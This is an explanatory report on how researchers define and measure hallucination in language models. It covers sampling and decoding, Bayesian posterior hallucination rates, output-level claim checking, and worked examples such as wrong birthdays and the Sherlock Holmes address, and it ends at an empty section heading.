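# Hallucination as a property of a language model's conditional distribution or of its single outputs

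## Sampling from a language model, and two ways to define hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They sometimes produce statements that are fluent, specific and false, such as an invented dissertation title or a wrong date of birth, and researchers call these outputs hallucinations. The word has no agreed definition. Many researchers judge each output on its own and call it a hallucination if it is false. Others compare an output with a set of probabilities and call it a hallucination if it is improbable given the task or the facts that the context points to.

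### From a distribution to one answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary simplified to four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all four exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, called "conditional" because they depend on the context.

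The program then appends the chosen token to the context, and the network computes a new distribution for the next token. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for an answer of any length, so a model assigns a probability to every possible complete answer, even though no program lists them all. In the study of hallucination, the conditional distribution means the probabilities of all possible answers, given a particular prompt.

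Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. Each token covers a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the token the dart hits comes next in the text. In Aboulalaâ's example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.45, so the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one. The same model with the same context therefore produces the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin add that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model writes the month of a date first and gives "October" a probability of 0.4, spread evenly over 31 days, and "March" 0.3, all of it on the 7th. Greedy decoding starts with "October"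 and ends on a date with a probability of about 0.013, although "March 7" had a probability of 0.3.

Most systems adjust the distribution before sampling from it. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Nucleus truncation removes the long tail of odd tokens by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text sampled without truncation will almost certainly contain at least one odd token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems in 2026 normally use both adjustments. Any hallucination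 rate therefore depends on these settings as well as on the model.

### Three wrong birthdays

On 11 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to reply with a day and month only "if you know". It replied 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

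If we ignore 29 February and, for now, the reply "I don't know", the question has 365 possible answers, of which 364 are wrong. A model with no information about Kalai might give each date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. Three draws would all miss the true date about 99% of the time, and would all differ from one another about 99% of the time. Greedy decoding would return the same date all three times. A reader could easily mistake this repetition for knowledge, even though that date might be only slightly more probable than the others.

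The even spread is an idealisation. Three draws are far too few to show the shape of a distribution, and a model might favour 1 January for reasons unrelated to Kalai.

It also matters that all three draws came from one model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, opens with an example from November 2025 in which ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB. Because the example has only one draw from each model, it shows that three systems can all be wrong, but almost nothing about how widely any one of them spreads its probability across possible answers.

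### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Some definitions of hallucination use terms from Bayesian statistics to compare an answer with what the evidence supports. In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the term mechanism, written f, for the unknown rule or fact that generates correct answers in a task. They write f* for the true mechanism. In the birthday example, each mechanism is a candidate fact, such as "the birthday is 1 January", and there are 365 of them.

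The prior is the probability of each mechanism before any evidence, here 1/365. If the prompt adds that Kalai's birthday is in autumn, Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior. It multiplies each mechanism's prior by the probability of the evidence under that mechanism, then rescales the results to sum to 1. September, October and November have 91 days, so 91 mechanisms rise to 1/91, about 1.1% each, and the other 274 fall to zero.

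Evidence is usually less conclusive than this. A source might name the right date 90% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the wrong ones. If the prior was uniform and the source names 3 October, the posterior probability is 90% for 3 October and about 0.03% for each other date.

The posterior predictive is a distribution over answers, where the posterior is a distribution over mechanisms. To obtain it, one takes the probability of an answer under each mechanism and averages, weighting by the posterior:

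p(answer | question, evidence) = Σ_f p(answer | question, f) × p(f | evidence)

When the prompt fixes the format, each mechanism yields exactly one answer and the two distributions contain the same probabilities. Without a fixed format, they differ. For example, if writers use "7 October" and "October 7" equally often, the 91 autumn mechanisms yield 182 possible answers, each with a probability of 1/182, even though the uncertainty about the birthday itself hasn't changed.

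A real model's conditional distribution may not resemble a posterior predictive. Jesson and colleagues study prompts that contain worked examples of a task, and they say they have to assume the resemblance. The arithmetic above doesn't stop a network from leaving some probability on 1 January after a prompt has ruled it out.

### Calibration and uncertainty

"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. Confidence calibration means that answers given with confidence c are correct a fraction c of the time. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A model that assigns 1/365 confidence to each birthday guess meets this standard if one guess in 365 is right, so a well-calibrated model can still be wrong nearly always.

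Calibration to the training distribution compares the model with text instead of with the truth. If a group of texts makes up 20% of the training distribution, the model should give that group a total probability of about 20%. This differs from calibration to the truth when the texts are wrong. If 80% of the training texts that state a certain person's birthday repeat the same misprint, a model that matches the texts will produce the misprint about 80% of the time when stating that birthday. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about single tokens, arguing that calibration on the next token does not imply anything about whether the finished statement is true.

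Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with evidence. For example, seeing a person's birth certificate raises the probability assigned to their true birthday from 1/365 to nearly 1. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the mechanism is known. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where extra data cannot improve the forecast beyond 50%. In language, aleatoric uncertainty usually arises because there are several good answers or, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, several equally correct ways to phrase one answer.

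The distinction matters because the two kinds can produce identical distributions. Suppose a model has learned only that Kalai's birthday is in autumn. For both "When is Kalai's birthday?" and "Name any date in autumn," a sensible distribution gives each of 91 dates a probability of 1/91. A date sampled from it is false with probability 90/91 as an answer to the first prompt, but never false as an answer to the second. So a wide spread alone doesn't show that a model is hallucinating, and one has to know or estimate which answers the true mechanism would allow.

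The line between the two kinds also depends on how the problem is modeled. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that it is unambiguous only within a chosen model of analysis. For example, a demographer treats the birthday of a child not yet conceived as a matter of chance. A few years later, that birthday is a fact that a stranger doesn't know.

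### The two kinds of definition

Under an output-level definition, a checker can label one answer a hallucination without looking at the probabilities of other answers. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. A checker applying this description to "03-07" needs the reply and the true date. "Confident" here refers to how the answer is stated, and a bare "03-07" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3% or 99%.

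Kalai and colleagues also define an error rate, the total probability that a model gives to false or otherwise invalid answers. That rate is a property of the whole distribution, but it still relies on an output-level definition, because each answer has to be fact-checked before the probabilities of the invalid ones can be added up.

A distribution-level definition of hallucination requires a probability distribution over answers, not only a fact check. Jesson and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that is improbable under the true mechanism, f*. Since f* is usually unknown, they estimate a hallucination rate by weighting the candidate mechanisms by the posterior. For birthdays, f* allows exactly one date, so judging an answer under f* gives the same result as a fact check. The results can differ when the posterior is used in place of f*, because whether an answer counts as a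 hallucination then depends on how well the evidence supports it, and somebody has to choose how much support is enough.

Truth and support can vary independently, which gives four cases. The comments in the table take "support" to mean probability under the posterior.

| | The evidence supports the answer well | The evidence supports the answer poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | "14 March" for Albert Einstein, a date that many training texts repeat. Not a hallucination on either view. | A date drawn from an even spread over 365 that happens to be Kalai's birthday. It passes a fact check, but it is a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right. |
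| **The answer is false** | "12 May" for an actor born on 21 May, after hundreds of websites copied one misprint (an invented case). It fails a fact check, although the evidence favours it. | "03-07" for Kalai. A hallucination on both views. |

The lucky guess and the copied misprint are the cases in dispute. The example of the misprinted actor is invented, but Kalai and colleagues list factual errors in training data, which models can reproduce, among the sources of false output. Models are unlikely to get Einstein's date wrong because they seldom err on facts that their training data repeats often and correctly.

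Lucky guesses hardly affect the total number of hallucinations about birthdays, because they happen only once in 365 tries. They matter much more when there are few options. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions on which it has no evidence, each answer amounts to a coin toss. A fact check will count about 50 of the answers as hallucinations, while all 100 qualify under a definition that requires the evidence to clearly favour an answer.

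The choice of definition also determines what a test must record. A fact check needs only one answer per question and a reliable answer key. A test of evidential support needs the exact context, an estimate of what the evidence warranted, and either the probabilities behind the answer or many repeated samples. It can sometimes be run without an answer key, which is useful when nobody knows the truth, but then it cannot detect the copied misprint.

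Whether "I don't know" is a remedy depends on the case. For Kalai's birthday, it removes both the false dates and the lucky guess, and Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid reply. But a test that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing, since, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a wild guess may be right while a blank always scores zero. For the actor whose date was misprinted, a model that abstains only when its evidence is weak will still answer "12 May", and correcting the error takes better data. Under distribution-level definitions, a mechanism that yields only dates gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, so the most honest reply available would count as a hallucination unless the definition makes an exception for it.

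## Definitions that label a single output as false

Researchers check an answer for hallucination by comparing it with a standard of truth. They have changed that standard several times since they began to apply the word "hallucination" to text, from the sentence being translated, to the document being summarised, to facts about the world.

### From bad translations to any fluent falsehood

The word "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it meant usefully inventing detail, for example when a program sharpens a low-resolution picture.

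In machine translation, "hallucination" became the name of an error. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* for translations "completely untethered from the source material". According to *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they altered the source sentence slightly and checked whether the translation became vastly different, so they needed two outputs to identify one hallucination. Later researchers judged each translation by itself, looking for text detached from its source.

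*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained anything the source document didn't support. The paper introduced a distinction, still in use, between intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material the document doesn't contain. One article in the study was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A system that wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" produced an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions Khan and the office but nothing in it indicates that he had held it. Another system dated the election to 2016, which was correct but still an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't mention the year.

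Annotators examined summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four systems. They also found hallucinations in 77% of the summaries that the BBC's own journalists had written, mostly because journalists add background. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. When annotators checked the best system's hallucinations against outside sources, over 90% were erroneous. So a lack of support in the article was a good sign that a claim was false in the systems' summaries, but not in the journalists'.

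Ji and colleagues then defined the two terms slightly differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that adds an unmentioned Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. Some errors change category as a result. The article on Goldsmith neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor, so that error is intrinsic by the 2020 definition and extrinsic by the 2022 one.

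Chatbots often answer without a source document, and the standard for hallucination shifted again. Interconnects' *Specifying hallucinations*, a post from the early chatbot period, gives the example of a model that dates Barack Obama's inauguration to 2008 instead of 2009, which people would call a hallucination simply because it is wrong. "Extrinsic" also gained new meanings. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean inconsistent with the training data, while *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it to mean inconsistent with "training data or reality". Researchers have not agreed on a new standard. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or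 plausible error.

### The unified definition

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that all these definitions share one structure and differ only in how they fill in a few components.

The reference world, W, determines what counts as true for the task. It may be a source document, a database, a set of real-world facts or the state of a game. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions or dialogue, and R is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are allowed. In chess, a state is a position on the board and a history is the sequence of moves that led to it.

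The view function, V, selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x. In the worked examples, this is the part available to the model. The conflict policy, P, specifies which source prevails when sources disagree, for example "retrieved documents override the model's memory".

Next, a person or program breaks the output y into a set of atomic claims, C(y). A truth function assigns each claim c one of three values, true, false or unknown, and is written T_{W,P}(x, c) because its verdicts depend on the reference world and the policy. The output hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if

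there is a claim c in C(y) such that T_{W,P}(x, c) = false.

Under this definition, an output is a hallucination if it contains at least one false claim. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count, and the condition does not depend on the view. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model has no documents to consult, so its view is empty, but the answer "Haruki Murakami" is still a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse.

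### Sherlock Holmes under two policies

Liu and colleagues open with a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. They suggest that a researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not.

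In this framework, the disagreement comes from P. Suppose W contains both the passage and general knowledge about the world. The reply makes two claims, that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. If the passage overrides general knowledge, the second claim is false because the passage gives an address, so the reply is a hallucination whether or not the first claim is true. If general knowledge overrides the passage, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination.

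The opposite reply, "221B Baker Street", gets the opposite verdicts if the extractor treats it as a claim about where a real person lives.

| Reply | The passage overrides general knowledge | General knowledge overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Fictional, no real address" | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "221B Baker Street" | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

The model doesn't change between the columns. The proviso about a real person matters because most readers would take "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" to mean "in the stories", and with those words added the claim is true under both policies. So the verdict depends on the claim's wording as well as on P.

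### An earnings summary, claim by claim

In another example, the input is a short news article about an invented company, TechCorp. It reports third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and the chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply chain disruptions for the shortfall. The model's summary has TechCorp beating expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praising its strong performance. W is the article, the model sees all of it, and P makes it the only source of truth. Liu and colleagues extract three claims:

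1. TechCorp reported revenue of $2.1 billion. This is true.
2. TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations. This is false, because the article reports a miss.
3. Smith praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues mark this false too, because Smith was explaining a shortfall.

The second claim is enough to decide the verdict. The third is clearly false only because this example's W includes a rule that the article describes the events completely. Without that rule, "unknown" would be a reasonable value, since an executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company.

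Extrinsic hallucinations count as hallucinations in this framework only under the completeness rule. Ji and colleagues define them as statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Such a statement seems to be "unknown" in Liu and colleagues' terms, and they don't count unknown claims as hallucinations. To match the older definition, a benchmark designer has to declare the document complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Under that assumption, the correct "2016" in the summary about the London election would also count as false.

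Under some choices of W, hallucination is not the same as falsehood. Bang and colleagues also label single outputs, but they compare them with the training data and the prompt instead of with the world. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 games, but they do not call it a hallucination. They do call the answer "Paris" a hallucination when the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town.

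Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They distinguish these from planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is poor, and from incentive errors, where training rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page without one has hallucinated the button. If it instead clicks the wrong one of two real buttons, it may only have planned badly.

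The formal condition cannot distinguish false beliefs from bad incentives, because it applies only to the claims. DeepSeek-V3's "03-07" for Adam Kalai's birthday is false in W whether the model had encoded that date as a fact or was guessing among 365 dates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal picture could hallucinate through overconfidence.

### Splitting an answer into claims

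The framework doesn't specify how to obtain C(y), and the choice can change the verdict. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Some tools break text into triples of subject, relation and object, and one of the resulting triples is "France, has population of, 64.5 million". A checker that compares this triple with a total that includes the overseas departments will mark it false and so label a true sentence a hallucination. Other tools keep the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim false even if the population is correct. The TriQua method counts the core statement and its two qualifiers as three units, so a sentence with only the year wrong scores two out of three. This score is fairer, but it doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict, because the sentence still contains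 something false.

Claim extraction is also unstable in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored long answers with VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and checks each against web search results. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Two of the researchers labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

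Designers also set limits on claim extraction. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the extractor to copy claims exactly as written, however implausible, so that it doesn't correct the errors it is supposed to expose. It also caps the list at ten claims. If an answer contains 30 claims, at least 20 go unchecked, and any of them could be false.

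Liu and colleagues reply that any evaluation of free-form text must decide which claims to judge, and that naming C(y) lets readers inspect that decision. This is a fair defence against rival definitions, which have the same problem. But a statement such as "this output hallucinates with respect to W and P" is still incomplete until someone also specifies the extractor.

### Hedged claims

If a model writes that Kalai's birthday is "probably 3 July", Liu and colleagues say an extractor must not reduce this to "Kalai's birthday is 3 July". Their framework excludes such hedged claims unless they include something falsifiable, such as "70% likely".

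Even a numerical probability is hard to check from a single output. Neither a birthday on 3 July nor one on another date would refute "70% likely". A checker could call the figure false if W contained a different probability, as when a model misquotes a weather forecast. Otherwise the checker has to test whether the model's confidence is calibrated, which requires many outputs.

Benchmark designers handle hedges in incompatible ways. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims in peer reviews but first discards speculative statements. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, leaves out predictions and opinions but keeps any qualifier that matters to a factual claim. The scoring guide in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treats "likely" and "often" as part of the claim, so the claim needs less evidence. The same hedged falsehood might therefore be excluded from one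 test and pass another.

Some researchers define hallucination specifically to exempt hedged errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define hallucinations as confident errors, so an error with a suitable hedge is only a hypothesis. A model could then avoid hallucinating by hedging everything, so they require a hedge to reflect the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer: "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. With this requirement, a checker needs evidence about the other answers the model might have given, as well as the reply's text and the facts.

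### Unverifiable claims and fiction

In a third example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, the invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The system retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about Freedstadt as false and the population claim as unknown.

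These verdicts are hard to reconcile. If W describes the real world, Freedonia has no inhabitants, so the claim about its population is as false as the claim about its capital. If W describes the film, the lack of a real capital does not show that Freedstadt is wrong. Liu and colleagues seem to judge the capital by the real world and the population by the fictional one. The framework allows either choice, but a designer who works with fiction has to specify which world each claim is about.

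The example also shows how lenient the label "unknown" can be. If the model had stated only the population, it would have invented a number, but the definition would not have counted this as a hallucination. A rule that treats unsupported claims as failures would catch the invented number. The prompts in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for checking text against a document, use such a rule. They treat a claim as unsupported if the document contradicts or is neutral towards any component of it.

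Under the stricter rule, VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that write long answers. Among the manually checked claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore correctly labeled 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A rate that counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination will therefore include many errors by the checker.

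Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference world. They recommend using a bounded and dated source, such as a Wikipedia snapshot, and say that the test then measures consistency with that source rather than absolute truth. The problem disappears in artificial settings such as their HalluWorld benchmark, where a program can compute the truth of each claim. Elsewhere, an evaluator has to either let some fabricated claims pass or mark some true claims as hallucinations, and should at least report separately the claims that the source doesn't settle.

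### Long answers

Because one false claim is enough to label an answer false, long answers fail more often than short ones of the same quality, and a model could lower its hallucination rate just by writing less. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then contains a falsehood about 10% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims about 64% of the time.

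Real answers can contain many unsupported claims. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced about 28 claims per biography, of which only 12 were supported according to VeriScore. If unsupported claims counted as false, the typical biography would be labeled false, and a yes-or-no label could hardly distinguish biographies with a few false claims from those with many.

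The usual alternative is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. But short answers can score higher on precision too. Of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, the one with the highest precision on biographies gave answers of about one sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. They recommend publishing claim counts alongside the scores.

The framework's truth function returns a value for every claim, so a benchmark can report how many claims were false as well as whether any were. The count is more informative for a long biography, but labeling the whole output false for any false claim may be right for a drug dose or a legal citation, where a single error can cause harm.

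### From labels to rates

An output-level definition labels answers, but it also gives every model a hallucination rate. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the step explicit. Gumaan defines an indicator H(M, x), which is 1 if model M's output for input x contains a hallucination and 0 if it is completely faithful to an ideal, truthful output. The hallucination risk is the indicator's expected value over a distribution of inputs, 𝒳:

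R_hall(M) = E_{x∼𝒳}[H(M, x)]

If 8 of every 100 inputs lead to a hallucination, the risk is 0.08. This formula assumes one output per input, which suits greedy decoding. A model that samples its answers may hallucinate on one draw and not on the next, so the rate for a single prompt has to cover all possible answers. Let B(x, y) be 1 if answer y is bad for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Then

rate(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × B(x, y)

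This is the same sum as in Kalai and colleagues' error rate, except that any output-level rule can define B. Averaging the sum over prompts gives the risk for a model that samples.

Suppose a model in the Sherlock Holmes example replies "221B Baker Street" with probability 0.7 and "Fictional, no real address" with probability 0.3. If the passage overrides general knowledge, only the second reply is bad, so the hallucination rate is 0.3. If general knowledge overrides the passage, the rate is 0.7. If the model uses greedy decoding and this returns the more probable reply, the rates become 0 and 1, respectively.

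Other rules for B give other rates. Cossio describes a formal definition in which each input has only one correct output and any other output counts as a hallucination. If the correct output is "7 October" and a model writes "October 7" half the time, the hallucination rate is 0.5, even though a fact check would find no errors.

Jesson and colleagues' true hallucination rate has the same form, but whether an answer belongs in the set B depends on its probability under the true mechanism instead of on a truth function. Both kinds of definition therefore give a rate for a whole distribution, and they differ in which answers belong in B.

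## Definitions based on probability given the context

In Jesson and colleagues' definition, an answer is bad if it is improbable under the true mechanism f*. They developed this definition for in-context learning, in which a prompt contains worked examples of a task followed by a new question. Nobody retrains the model for the task, so the examples have to show what kind of answer the question calls for.

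### Worked examples as evidence about a mechanism

One of their prompts contains four news snippets labeled Sports, Science, World and Business, and an unlabeled fifth snippet about British canoeists. They sampled 24 labels from Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. Eighteen were "Sports", which is correct, and six were wrong, so the model's hallucination rate on this prompt was 25%. The wrong labels included "Olympics" and "Athletics". These count as wrong because the task permits only four labels, though either might describe the story well, and four examples are not enough to rule out other labels.

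In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, each task has a mechanism f, which gives a probability to every possible answer to every question. Given f, the examples are independent of one another. Let D stand for n examples, each with a question x_i and an answer y_i. The probability of D is then an average over all candidate mechanisms:

p(D) = Σ_f p(f) × p(x_1, y_1 | f) × … × p(x_n, y_n | f)

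The examples update the prior p(f) to a posterior p(f | D). In the news task, each additional example with a label from the same set of four raises the probability of "choose one of these four labels" relative to "name the topic in one word". An ideal Bayesian predictor uses the posterior predictive distribution to answer the new question.

Jesson and colleagues argue that the existence of f is a weak assumption, because f can be a table that lists the probability of every question-and-answer pair. The assumption that a real language model's conditional distribution comes close to the posterior predictive is much stronger. Their method of estimating the hallucination rate depends on this second assumption, but their definitions make sense without it.

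### Likely sets and hallucination rates

They build up the hallucination rate in four definitions:

1. A (1 − ε)-likely set for a mechanism f and a question x is any set of answers A whose total probability under f is at least 1 − ε.
2. Once somebody has chosen a likely set A(f, x) for each mechanism and question, an answer y is a hallucination with respect to f and x if it lies outside A(f, x).
3. The true hallucination rate (THR) is the probability that an answer sampled from the predictive distribution lies outside the likely set of the true mechanism: THR(f*, x) = Σ_y p(y | x, D) × 1[y ∉ A(f*, x)]. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
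4. The posterior hallucination rate (PHR) is the expected THR, given the examples: PHR(x) = Σ_f p(f | D) × THR(f, x).

In the true hallucination rate (THR), the predictive distribution determines how often each answer appears, and the distribution under the true mechanism f* determines which answers count as hallucinations. Computing the THR therefore requires f*, while the posterior hallucination rate (PHR) requires only the posterior over mechanisms.

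For numerical answers, integrals replace the sums. Suppose the mechanism is a straight line with normally distributed noise, and ε is 0.05. A natural likely set is the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the noise around the line. A predictor that sampled from this exact distribution would still give an answer outside the interval 5% of the time, so under this definition even a perfect predictor can have a hallucination rate of up to ε.

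### A quantile instead of a fixed cut-off

The first definition allows many different likely sets. If the prompt is "Name any date in autumn" and the mechanism gives 91 dates equal probability, any 87 of them together have a probability above 95%, so somebody could exclude four perfectly good dates. Jesson and colleagues remove most of this freedom by ranking answers by their log-probability under the mechanism:

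A(f, x) = {y : log p(y | x, f) ≥ Q_ε(f, x)}

Here Q_ε is the ε-quantile of the log-probabilities of answers that f generates. An answer is a hallucination if its log-probability is below this quantile, in a tail that contains at most a fraction ε of f's answers. The 91 autumn dates all have the same log-probability, so none falls below the quantile and all stay in the likely set.

Jesson and colleagues say they use a quantile because it makes membership of the set easy to check. A quantile also avoids a problem with fixed thresholds. A rule such as "probability below 0.05" would reject every autumn date, because each has a probability of only 0.011. It would also reject long texts made up of likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 29 tokens already falls below 0.05, and a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. A typical long answer passes a quantile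 rule because the other answers that the mechanism would produce are about equally improbable.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* does use a fixed cut-off. It calls a response y hallucinatory if

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε

In this formula, f is the language model, and v checks whether the response agrees with the input or with external knowledge. The rule works if p_v means the probability that the response passes the check. A correct answer could then score 0.95 even if it were 300 words long. If p_v meant the probability of generating that exact text, nearly every long response would be a hallucination. On the first reading, the survey's definition is close to an ordinary fact check, where ε sets how much doubt the checker tolerates and the probabilities of other answers aren't needed.

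Under a quantile-based definition, a correct answer can still count as a hallucination because its phrasing is rare. Jesson and colleagues discuss an integral whose value is 18, which a model might write as "18", "eighteen" or "XVIII". If the mechanism gave these forms probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 (invented figures), the Roman numeral would be a hallucination at ε = 0.05. Semantic entropy, discussed later in this report, avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning.

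### A task with three possible answers

To see how the rates work, suppose the examples in a prompt leave two candidate mechanisms, f1 with posterior probability 0.8 and f2 with 0.2, and the question has three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability under f1 | Probability under f2 | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

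The predictive probability of a, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.78. With ε = 0.05, the likely set of f1 contains only a, and the likely set of f2 contains only b. If f1 is the true mechanism, a sampled answer is a hallucination when it is b or c, so the THR is 0.22. If f2 is the true mechanism, a and c are hallucinations and the THR is 0.79. Weighting the two rates by the posterior gives

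PHR = 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.334

These rates apply when the program samples its answers. With greedy decoding, it always returns a, so it hallucinates only when f2 is the true mechanism, which has probability 0.20.

Adding one more example to the prompt, with the same question and the answer a, raises the posterior probability of f1 to 0.995 and lowers the PHR with sampling to about 0.04. Further evidence cannot lower it below 0.03, because either mechanism alone produces an answer outside its likely set 3% of the time.

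The choice of ε matters at least as much. At ε = 0.02, b joins the likely set of f1 and a joins the likely set of f2, so only c counts as a hallucination under either mechanism. The PHR drops from 0.334 to 0.01, although the model and the evidence are the same.

### Improbable for the mechanism or for the model

The example also shows that an answer can be improbable under the true mechanism but probable under the model's predictive distribution. If f2 is the true mechanism, the answer a is a hallucination at ε = 0.05 even though its predictive probability is 0.78, while b is not a hallucination although its predictive probability is only 0.21. A detector that flagged answers with low predictive probability would flag b and miss a. Jesson and colleagues define hallucination by probability under the mechanism, and the model's confidence in an answer is only indirect evidence of that probability.

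The unknown birthday, with its 365 equally likely dates, is the extreme case. Its PHR is 364/365, or about 99.7%, because a sampled date has that chance of missing the true one. The predictor is still perfectly Bayesian, because it gives every date the probability that the evidence warrants. Greedy decoding doesn't help, since any fixed date has the same chance of being wrong. A high PHR can therefore result from missing evidence alone, even when the predictor correctly uses the evidence it has.

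Jesson and colleagues apply the same idea to entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. The average entropy under each mechanism is the aleatoric part, and they subtract it from the entropy of the predictive distribution to get the epistemic part. In the three-answer example, the total is 0.82 bits, of which 0.22 is aleatoric and 0.60 epistemic. In the birthday example, all 8.5 bits are epistemic. Their estimates of epistemic uncertainty correlated strongly with the PHR in both their synthetic and language experiments.

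### Estimating the rate from samples

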